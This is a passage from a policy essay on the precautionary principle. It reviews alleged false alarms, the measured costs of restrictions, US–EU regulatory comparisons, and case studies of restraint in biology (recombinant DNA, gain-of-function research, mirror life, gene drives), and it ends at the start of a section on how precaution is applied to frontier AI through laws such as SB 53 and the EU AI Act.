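Governments did better with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They signed a treaty in 1987, thirteen years after the first warning but before scientists had published the aircraft measurements that tied the Antarctic ozone hole to these chemicals. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a UN estimate that the restrictions avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Paul Newman and his colleagues at NASA simulated a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. The restrictions also slowed global warming, because the chemicals are powerful greenhouse gases.

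These cases show that ignoring a warning can do great harm, but not how often warnings are right, because the agency chose most of the cases because the harm was real. However, researchers are given little money to look for harm. Gee reports that only about 3 per cent of the €28.5 billion in EU research funding for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology went to studying their possible hazards.

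### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

While preparing the 2001 volume, the agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases by searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewing experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of books and websites critical of regulation.

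They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that it did not exist. Only four of the 88 passed. Their table of cases breaks down like this:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones |
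| No government acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution had dangers of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Two of the four false alarms did not involve restricting a technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return in force, but the disease did not. In 1976 twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey caught a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus that had killed tens of millions, so President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease after about 40 million people had been vaccinated. By then they had reports of 107 cases of the nerve disease, six of them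 fatal.

One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. This would have kept both options open, but the committee never properly discussed it. Some members reasonably worried that distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill, as it had in 1957. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong given what scientists knew.

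The other two false alarms did involve restrictions. American regulators required a cancer warning on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism behind these tumours doesn't seem to apply to people. Regulators also held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria, although the World Health Organization had judged it safe for consumers by 1981.

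Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced. In *Regulatory False Positives*, the statistician Louis Anthony Cox (2007) objects that the reviewers in an earlier version of the study labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, he says they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and contested statistical associations as known causes. He argues that such criteria could lead reviewers to classify even a non-existent risk as real. The reviewers' list does contain some odd verdicts, such as classing monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that most food regulators consider safe in normal amounts, as a real risk.

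The unsettled cases affect the false-alarm rate even more than the doubtful verdicts do. Without the 24 cases ruled out for other reasons, such as that no government had acted, 64 remain. Of the 32 with a clear scientific verdict, four were false alarms, or one in eight. If the 32 unsettled cases were all false alarms too, which the study doesn't rule out, the figure would be 36 out of 64, or more than half.

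The 88 cases are not a sample of precautionary rules, so neither figure is the share of such rules that are mistaken. Critics of regulation picked most of the cases, presumably as the most embarrassing examples they could find, which should raise the number of false alarms. But a rule that keeps a harmless product off the market may never appear on such a list, since companies have little reason to keep studying a product they cannot sell. False alarms can also last, although Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can quickly catch over-regulation. The warning on saccharin stayed for more than twenty years, and by Hansen and Tickner's own account, American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for about as long.

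They also argue that mistaken precautions encourage innovation. The swine flu programme led to a national system for tracking disease, and saccharin had discouraged companies from developing other sweeteners. These benefits are real, but a complete comparison must include what the same researchers and money would otherwise have produced.

### What restrictions have cost

Sunstein's objection that restrictions have victims was partly a point of logic, but economists have since tried to count the victims. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors and burned imported fossil fuels instead, which raised electricity prices more in some regions than in others. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, used these differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity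 use and how many more died in cold weather. They estimated that the higher prices caused about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28 per cent of the population. They compared this with about 130 deaths that others had projected from the radiation and 1,232 from the evacuation.

That comparison is the main weakness. The shutdown could not prevent an accident that had already happened, so its benefit depends on the accidents that might have followed. The extra deaths from cold come to 320 a year. If another accident would have killed about 1,360 people, as this one did on the same figures, the shutdown saved lives on balance only if the yearly chance of another accident was above roughly 24 per cent. No engineer thought the chance was anywhere near that high, so the criticism of the shutdown still holds, at least if deaths are all that matters. It is also hard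 to separate the effect of higher prices from that of the government's appeals to save energy. Most of the deaths blamed on the accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution.

One study of innovation looked at medical implants. Around 1990, two manufacturers went bankrupt after their jaw and breast implants failed, and patients sued the companies that had supplied the raw materials. One supplier, the chemical company DuPont, had sold the jaw implant maker a few cents' worth of Teflon per device. Large suppliers earned little from implants, so after the lawsuits many stopped selling to any implant maker.

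In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), Galasso and Luo compared US patents for implants with those for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where demand might have fallen anyway. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the others. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This suggests that the loss of suppliers caused the decline. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later.

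Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. They did not estimate how many injuries the extra caution prevented, so we can't tell from their figures whether patients were better or worse off. They also chose a case in which they expected liability to do unusual damage. Two earlier studies, one of them their own, found that greater liability went with more innovation on average. In one, companies that spent more on liability insurance also did more research. In the other, patents for medical devices fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, perhaps because doctors then had less reason to want safer devices. A later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, finds that lawsuits made medical device firms less likely to introduce new products in the affected categories, but did not reduce their patenting. Precaution can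 therefore slow some innovation and encourage other kinds. It seems to do most harm when it drives away a supplier that many small inventors depend on, which Galasso and Luo think could also happen in AI and robotics.

The most bitter argument about the harm done by precaution concerns Golden Rice, which was genetically engineered to supply vitamin A. A lack of this vitamin blinds and kills children in poor countries. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) used an option-value model to estimate that India's government must have valued the risks at no less than $199 million a year for about a decade to justify waiting. They also estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because of the delay.

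That estimate assumes that the rice was ready in the early 2000s and that people would have grown and eaten it. But the first version contained little of the nutrient, a much better one appeared only in 2005, and yields in later field trials in the Philippines were disappointing. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover have blamed these breeding problems, more than regulation, for the delay. Precaution did stop the rice later. The Philippines approved it for farmers in 2021, but a court halted planting in 2024 because scientists had not settled whether it was safe.

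### Is Europe more cautious than America?

Many people believe that Europe regulates while America invents, and they cite this as evidence that precaution holds back innovation. The political scientist David Vogel compared the two more carefully in *The politics of precaution* (2012). He found that American health, safety and environmental rules were stricter than Europe's from 1960 to 1990, and that Europe's then became stricter.

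Vogel relied on prominent cases, which may not be typical. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tried to avoid this problem in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* by taking a random sample. They gathered almost 12,000 mentions of risks from books and articles, removed those that no government could regulate, and merged duplicates until they had 2,878. They then drew 100 at random and scored how strictly Europe and the United States had regulated them each year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant average difference over the whole period, and only a modest shift towards greater European caution after about 1990.

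According to Fabry and Garbasso (2014), the United States was on average more cautious than Europe about 36 of the 100 risks. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, report that the two were equally cautious throughout about roughly a third of the risks, and that only 5 per cent followed Vogel's pattern of the two sides changing places. In their separate case studies, Europe became stricter about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, while the United States became stricter about mad cow disease, fine particles in the air, smoking and terrorism.

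A random sample of risks gives a minor workplace hazard the same weight as climate change, so Europe could be far more cautious about the few technologies that matter most to the economy without changing the average much. The data also stop in 2004, before the EU passed its main laws on chemicals and AI. Still, anyone who blames Europe's slower growth on a general preference for precaution first has to show that Europe has one. Comparing how the two sides treated a single technology, such as genetically modified crops, is a fairer test.

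### Principles that start from the benefits

Some critics want another principle to replace or balance precaution. The philosopher Max More, a founder of the movement to overcome human limits through technology, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004. More considers the freedom to innovate highly valuable, even critical, to humanity. He would have officials judge risks by science rather than public feeling, count the opportunities lost through a restriction as fully as the harm it prevents, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the restriction.

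Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, went further in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that society can usually deal with problems as they arise. He would restrict a technology in advance only if someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm.

The European innovation principle is much milder. In 2013 the heads of twelve large companies, including the chemical producers BASF and Bayer, asked EU leaders to assess the effect on innovation whenever they consider a new rule. The EU mentioned the principle in the preamble to its 2021 law on research funding. Environmental groups suspected an attempt to weaken the precautionary principle, but as worded it only adds the effect on innovation to the things officials must examine.

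These principles differ most over irreversible harm. In 1935 government scientists in Queensland released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. A retired entomologist, Walter Froggatt, warned that the toads might become a pest, and the federal government briefly banned further releases before giving in to pressure from Queensland. The toads did little to the beetles. They spread across northern Australia and poisoned many of the native animals that tried to eat them, and nobody has found a way to remove them.

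| Principle | What officials would have done about the toads |
|---|---|
| Proactionary | Weighed the farmers' losses against the danger. More gives priority to irreversible effects over passing ones, but also to more certain threats over less certain ones, and here the two conflict |
| Permissionless innovation | Probably allowed the release, since Froggatt had a plausible prediction but no compelling proof, and planned to deal with any problems later |
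| European innovation principle | Estimated what farmers would lose without the toads, then decided on other grounds, including precaution |

Thierer recognises irreversible and catastrophic harm as a reason for acting early, but he also looks for harm that is highly probable and immediate. A plague of toads was irreversible but not obviously probable, and the same is true of most of the feared routes to extinction. His approach works well for a faulty phone app, which the maker can fix after complaints, but it offers little when the harm can't be dealt with afterwards. Under More's principle, officials can give extinction serious weight, but only if they can estimate how likely it is.

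A strict ban on irreversible releases would also have been a mistake. In 1926 Australian scientists released an Argentine moth whose caterpillars eat prickly pear, a cactus that had overrun an area about the size of the United Kingdom. Within about ten years the caterpillars had cleared most of it. Before the release, the scientists had offered the caterpillars crops and other plants, and found that they would starve rather than eat them. Nobody tested the toads nearly as carefully. Both releases were permanent, so officials could not have used irreversibility alone to decide which one to allow.

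### A record without an extinction

People survived every case in this record and could measure the damage, so even a perfect count of past mistakes would not directly show how often warnings of extinction are right. The false-alarm rate for food additives cannot be used as an estimate either, because toxicologists have tested thousands of chemicals and can learn from their errors.

The record is more useful for estimating the cost of caution. If we count only people alive today, value a life at $10 million and assume the average person has 40 years left, we can work out how much a restriction would have to lower the risk of extinction to make up for costs like those above.

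| Cost of the restriction | Reduction in extinction risk that would offset it |
|---|---|
| 1,280 deaths, as in Japan's cities | 1 in 6 million |
| $4.1 billion, as in one year of missing implants | 1 in 20 million |
| 1.4 million years of healthy life, as in India | 1 in 230,000 |

None of these restrictions concerned extinction, but losses of this size would be worth accepting for even a slight improvement in humanity's chances of survival. The losses could be far larger for a technology with many uses. In the earlier example of a technology that could prevent a tenth of all deaths, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 1,300 to make up for the 6 million lives lost.

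## What happened when dangerous biology was restricted?

Most of the restrictions in that record concerned products already on sale. Biologists have several times tried to restrict their work before it had hurt anyone, because they feared creating an organism that could copy itself and spread. These cases are closer to extinction risk than the saccharin case is, although only some of the feared organisms could plausibly threaten humanity.

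### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that an escaped bacterium might spread cancer from person to person. Nobody had done such an experiment, so there was no evidence that this would happen or that the experiment was safe. Berg postponed it.

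Two years later, biologists had a much easier way to join genes from different species, known as recombinant DNA, and many laboratories wanted to use it. Berg brought seven scientists together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Their open letter, published in *Science* that July, asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes or inserting genes from animal viruses, until an international conference had assessed the dangers. The letter had no legal force, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the halt, which was the first of its kind in science.

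About 150 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists attended the conference in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) describes the resulting compromise. Most experiments could resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. Low-risk work needed little more than ordinary care, while high-risk work needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants wanted to postpone a few experiments, such as those with genes from the most dangerous pathogens, until containment improved.

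The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into rules for its grant holders in 1976. Scientists then tested the original fear directly by putting the genes of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria in a high-security laboratory and giving the living bacteria to mice. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral genes infected none of the mice. NIH relaxed the rules in 1978 and again over the next few years, until most experiments were exempt. In August 2026 it proposed replacing the remaining rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend oversight to all biological hazards but remove "red tape" for low-risk research.

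The halt delayed research by about seven months. The rules that followed delayed some research on tumour viruses by years and could also inconvenience other researchers. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took his team to Porton Down, a British military site, to find a laboratory secure enough for work on the human insulin gene. They later discovered that they had copied a rat's gene by mistake. The company Genentech produced human insulin first by building the gene from chemicals, a method the rules did not cover.

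Asilomar has become the standard example of scientists preventing a danger in advance. In a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace describes the guidelines' designers as mostly scientists, which critics object to. The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that later used genetic engineering to develop weapons. Stanford had also applied for a patent on the new technique in November 1974, during the halt.

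The public got a say only afterwards, and only in a few places. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to examine them. The board, which included a nurse and an engineer, spent months hearing evidence and then let the work go ahead with slightly stricter safeguards. The scientists had feared that ordinary people would simply ban the research, so the outcome gives some support to the citizens' assemblies that Cremer and Kemp want.

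It's hard to say whether the halt was a success, because the danger turned out to be small. The scientists stopped when they knew little and relaxed the rules as they learned more, which is how a provisional precaution should work. But we don't know whether they would have kept to the rules if the tests had gone badly and a profitable industry had already depended on the experiments.

### Making pathogens more dangerous

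In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and the United States, announced that they had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely passes between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Supporters argued that the experiments would help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in the wild. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape.

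The experts' estimates of that risk differed by a factor of at least three million. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory doing such work had a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic each year. Ron Fouchier, who had led the Dutch experiment, calculated that his own laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

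Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed narrows the gap. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's calculation contains a serious mistake, and the risk is one in 10,000 a year if it does, the overall risk is about one in ten million a year. For a pandemic that would kill 20 million people, this means two expected deaths a year from each laboratory, compared with 2,000 at the lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. Useful experiments might justify two expected deaths a year, but the benefits would have to be far greater to justify 2,000.

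American policy has changed direction repeatedly since then.

| Date | Measure | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Bird flu researchers halt the work voluntarily | They resumed after a year |
| October 2014 | The government pauses funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous | It lifted the pause in December 2017 |
| December 2017 | A government panel reviews projects likely to create more dangerous pandemic pathogens | It had considered only three projects five years later |
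| May 2024 | The White House issues broader rules, to start on 6 May 2025 | The president ordered officials to revise or replace them the day before they were due to start |
| May 2025 | An executive order ends funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and asks for a new policy within 120 days | The policy took 441 days |
| July 2026 | The government bans funding for seven kinds of experiment | Suspended projects were still on hold in mid-November |

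The voluntary halt by flu researchers gave governments time to write rules, Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* when the first rules appeared in 2013. The 2014 pause followed a summer of accidents. A government laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The pause stopped 21 projects, but NIH soon exempted ten of them.

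The review system that replaced the pause depended on someone recognising that an experiment needed review. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the Covid virus without asking for NIH's permission, and NIH rebuked them. The combined virus was less lethal to mice than the original strain, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) explains. But the scientists could not be sure of that beforehand, so the result is little evidence of whether it was wise to skip the review.

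President Trump's order of May 2025 was much blunter. NIH suspended dozens of grants while officials were still defining the research they wanted to stop. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, puts the number at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it is an unlikely source of the next pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it.

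The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2025) told NIH in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions made the country more vulnerable to infectious disease. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of HIV and tuberculosis, pointed out that every suspended project had already passed a review of its biological hazards. Nobody has estimated how many deaths the suspensions will cause. But delaying research on a disease as common as tuberculosis by a year or more could easily kill people, and it is unclear what danger most of the suspensions removed.

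The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026 as the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It is an unusually clear example of a precautionary rule with all three parts filled in:

- **Harm condition:** The experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences". The examples range from a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals to trade losses for an important farm product.
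- **Knowledge condition:** The experiment aims at, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it escape a vaccine or recreating an extinct one.
- **Remedy:** The government will not fund it. If a dangerous result is merely possible, an independent board must first check that the experiment falls outside the ban.

Under the policy, scientists need not report an experiment for review if experts would consider a dangerous result technically possible but highly unlikely. This is sensible for a crop disease. For a virus that might kill millions, even a one in 1,000 chance of making it more contagious may be too high, yet some experts would call that highly unlikely. The policy sets the same standard of evidence for both, whereas Price's rule would require much less evidence of danger for the virus. The policy also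 bans dangerous research absolutely, but under a footnote, officials must weigh the benefits for new medicines before deciding what counts as dangerous.

Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said that officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). An ASM official told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

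The policy has two large gaps. It does not ban research that uses only private money, although institutions that also receive federal money must report such work. It also exempts purely computational work, so a scientist may design a dangerous virus on a computer as long as she does not make the virus.

Funding agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to explain how they would apply the policy. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed the suspended projects as waiting for NIH's instructions. By then the halt had lasted well over a year, though it was supposed to last about four months.

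### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" building blocks and its DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Chemists have made individual mirror proteins, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody can yet make a mirror cell, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some scientists think it is more than ten years away.

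In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror life. Several had been working towards it, and gave it up after talking to immunologists and ecologists. The synthetic biologist John Glass later described near-universal agreement that creating it would be "a very, very bad idea" (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Researchers rarely argue against their own project, and the fact that some did so here makes the warning more credible than one from a rival or a campaign group.

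Their argument starts from the fact that living things recognise each other's molecules largely by shape:

1. Immune systems detect bacteria with molecules that fit parts of them, as a key fits a lock. Many of these would not fit a mirror bacterium, so it might multiply inside a person before the body responded properly.
2. Animals and plants rely on similar defences, so the bacterium might infect a great many species.
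3. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in it, and the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. Little would then keep its numbers down in soil or water.
4. Much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness, but some nutrients have none. A mirror bacterium that lived on sunlight would need little besides carbon dioxide and minerals. The Indian microbiologist Deepa Agashe gives this example in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*.
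5. Doctors might protect some people with new drugs, but nobody could treat every forest and farm.

This is a credible chain of causes without a probability attached, like Teller's account of how a bomb might ignite the air. It passes Hopster's test for a real possibility because each step rests on well-understood biology. But the threat to humanity depends on the steps occurring together. A bacterium that escapes the immune system but starves in the soil would cause terrible disease in the people it infected, but would be much less likely to end humanity.

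Some scientists doubt the later steps, or that a mirror organism is possible at all. At a 2026 workshop of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, speakers suggested that natural barriers might prevent a mirror organism from reproducing. Others said that much about mirror biology was uncertain and that it was too early to choose measures against the risk.

If mirror bacteria turned out to be impossible to build, a ban on them would do little harm, so that possibility is a weak reason to oppose one. Doubts about which measures to take now are more serious, because a badly drawn rule could stop useful chemistry. The scientists who issued the warning tried to allow for this. According to a slide presentation to the National Academies that summarizes their position, research on mirror molecules for medicine should continue, nobody should create mirror bacteria given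 what is known now, and governments should consider rules for the technologies that could lead to them.

Those technologies are hard to restrict because they also have legitimate uses. A mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins would let companies produce mirror medicines much more cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. A chemist could work on it for years without intending to make anything alive.

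So far the restraint has held. The scientists behind the warning believe that nobody is actively trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The July 2026 US policy bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms but does not bind private companies or other countries. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for a global forum to decide on red lines, ECOticias reported. Huxiu noted in September that no government had passed a law against mirror life.

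RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States start by seeking an agreement with other scientific powers, especially China. It argues that secrecy would not work because the materials and skills are available around the world, and that an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. This seems right, because governments have little to gain from building mirror bacteria unless they suspect that someone else is. The bacteria would be a poor weapon, since they would also attack the country that released them.

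Collingridge thought that while a technology is still easy to control, people usually know too little about it to do so. Mirror life may be an exception, because scientists already know enough to see the danger and there are no factories to close.

### Gene drives and the vote in Abu Dhabi

An animal normally passes each of its gene copies to about half of its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself so that nearly all of the offspring inherit it. Suppose it starts in 1 per cent of the gene copies in a population of mosquitoes. If the drive works perfectly, does its carriers no harm and mating is random, a mosquito lacks it only if it received a copy without the drive from both parents. The share of copies without the drive is therefore squared in each generation, and after n generations it is

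0.99^(2ⁿ)

| Generations | Share of gene copies with the drive | Share with an ordinary gene |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 28% | 1% |
| 8 | 92% | 1% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 1% |

In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London wiped out caged mosquito populations within about a dozen generations, using a gene drive that makes females sterile. Mosquitoes can produce ten generations in about a year. Wild mosquitoes might evolve resistance, but a release on this scale would still be hard to call a small trial.

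Supporters of gene drives hope to use them to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. Conservationists are also interested in using them to remove rats from islands where the rats eat seabirds' eggs. Opponents fear that gene drives could damage food webs in ways nobody can predict or undo, and that engineered animals could spread into countries that never agreed to them. Few people on either side think a gene drive in mosquitoes could cause human extinction.

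In October 2025 the members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which include governments, campaign groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations, voted on two motions in Abu Dhabi. One, *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), called on members not to consider releasing engineered wild organisms that can reproduce and spread in nature. It described such engineering as irreversible and reaffirmed the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration. The other motion proposed a policy allowing members to consider engineered organisms for conservation.

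The moratorium lost by a single vote, according to *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (GMWatch, 2025), a report by opponents of the technology. The policy had 88 per cent support, according to *Innovation Wins* by Revive & Restore, which wants to use the technology. Many members must therefore have voted for both motions, or have opposed the moratorium while wanting some rules.

Supporters of the policy also warned of irreversible loss. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement IUCN World Conservation Congress 2025* (2025) pointed to more than a million species at risk of extinction, though it added that the policy was no "blanket endorsement". The Wildlife Conservation Society argued in *IUCN Members Choose Science and Ethics in Landmark Vote on Synthetic Biology* that the world could not risk rejecting tools that might protect people and nature. This argument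 is also precautionary, but it guards against the danger of doing nothing. The vote was a real case of Manson's problem, because both sides feared irreversible harm, one from a release and the other from extinctions.

Steel's consistency test helps a little here. The moratorium covered organisms that differ widely in how far they could spread. An American chestnut tree given one gene to protect it from a fungus would spread slowly, and foresters could cut it down. A gene drive in mosquitoes might cross a continent. A rule limited to organisms that spread themselves would have kept most of the protection while blocking far fewer uses, and it might have won the one extra vote it needed.

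Substitutes sometimes exist as well. On the Hawaiian island of Maui, mosquitoes carry a form of malaria that is killing off native birds. Conservationists release male mosquitoes with a bacterium that prevents the eggs of females they mate with from hatching. The effect fades when the releases stop, so conservationists have to keep paying for more, but they can also end the program if they change their minds.

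The IUCN's decisions do not bind governments, so the vote neither approved nor stopped any release. Governments still make those decisions, and can make them abruptly. In August 2025, Burkina Faso halted a malaria project days after the project released engineered male mosquitoes, even though the mosquitoes contained no gene drive.

### When restraint holds

The four cases differ in ways that affect how easily scientists could hold back.

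| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | More dangerous pathogens | Mirror life | Gene drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | Few laboratories, soon many | Many laboratories | Nobody yet | Few laboratories |
| Immediate profit | Small, soon large | Small | Small | Small, but large public benefits |
| Clear activity to stop | Yes, a short list of experiments | No | Yes for the organism, no for the steps towards it | Yes, release into the wild |
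| Safer substitute | Weakened bacteria, synthetic genes | Sometimes harmless strains | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Sometimes insects whose effect fades |

As with the 20 countries that could each cool the planet, one laboratory that ignores a voluntary restriction may be enough to defeat it. The chance that at least one will do so grows as more laboratories learn the technique. Voluntary restraint is therefore much more reliable while a technique is difficult, and it weakens as equipment gets cheaper, even if scientists remain just as careful.

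By the time Genentech was founded in 1976, scientists had already replaced the 1974 halt with rules that companies could accept, so commercial pressure did not end the halt. To keep a total ban for ten years, they would have had to ask people to give up genetically engineered insulin and a new industry. Mirror life has not yet faced commercial pressure. A company might one day want to make mirror medicines using mirror bacteria, and an agreement to restrict mirror life will be easier to reach before anyone has invested in that.

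A clear boundary seems to matter at least as much. In 1974 any biologist could tell whether she was about to put a tumour virus's genes into a bacterium. "Research that makes a pathogen more dangerous" is much harder to recognise, because bacteria and viruses change in the laboratory anyway and scientists often learn how a disease works by altering the pathogen that causes it. Officials with a vague definition first applied it too narrowly, so their panel saw only three projects in five years, and their successors then applied it too broadly and suspended tuberculosis research.

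The 1974 halt also had an expected end date. Scientists who stopped work in July knew that a conference would meet in February, and most were probably willing to lose seven months. The funding pause of 2014 had no such date and lasted three years. The 2025 order set a deadline, but the government missed it, and the researchers suffered from the delay. A deadline works better when the people who impose a halt also lose something if it runs late, as Berg and his colleagues would have.

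Tests can end a halt to research only if scientists can do them safely. Biologists could check their fears about recombinant DNA by giving altered bacteria to mice in a sealed room. Nobody should make a mirror bacterium to find out whether it would spread, but researchers can learn a good deal without one by testing whether human immune cells respond to mirror proteins, or how well ordinary microbes grow on the few nutrients a mirror bacterium could use. If immune cells responded strongly, scientists would have some reason to worry less, and if they didn't, governments would have a stronger case for turning a voluntary agreement into law.

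## How is precaution applied to advanced AI?

In 1974 biologists could list the experiments they were giving up, but AI developers would struggle to do the same because companies train the systems people fear most in much the same way as the models that already write software and help doctors. These feared systems are the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. Legislators and companies have therefore tried precautions that vary widely in strictness.

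| Remedy | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and monitoring | In American laws, usually more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | A very large training run is enough | Developers must supply information but need not show safety |
| Safeguards tied to tests | Whatever the company lists, such as help with biological weapons | Testers find a dangerous capability or cannot rule one out | The company, which judges its own evidence |
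| Emergency orders | Usually the same as for disclosure | The danger is imminent | The government |
| Approval before release | A danger that officials consider unacceptable | None, since a lack of evidence of safety is enough | The developer |
| Ban on superintelligence | Extinction or permanent loss of human control | A credible chance of disaster | Anyone who wants to lift the ban |

### Disclosure and monitoring

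California adopted the first American law on frontier models, SB 53, in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety plan, update it every year, and publish the results of their risk assessments before releasing a model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

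SB 53 has almost no knowledge condition. It covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, whether or not anyone has evidence that the model is dangerous. This is reasonable when the law requires only a published plan and some reports.

The European Union's AI Act has a broader harm condition, which includes serious effects on health, public security and fundamental rights. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026 and can also demand that they withdraw a model.

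The EU has delayed other parts of the Act, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Most rules on high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those on AI built into regulated products from August 2028. Critics' concerns about discrimination and product safety are reasonable, but the delay makes little difference to extinction risk because the EU left the duties for the most powerful models in place.

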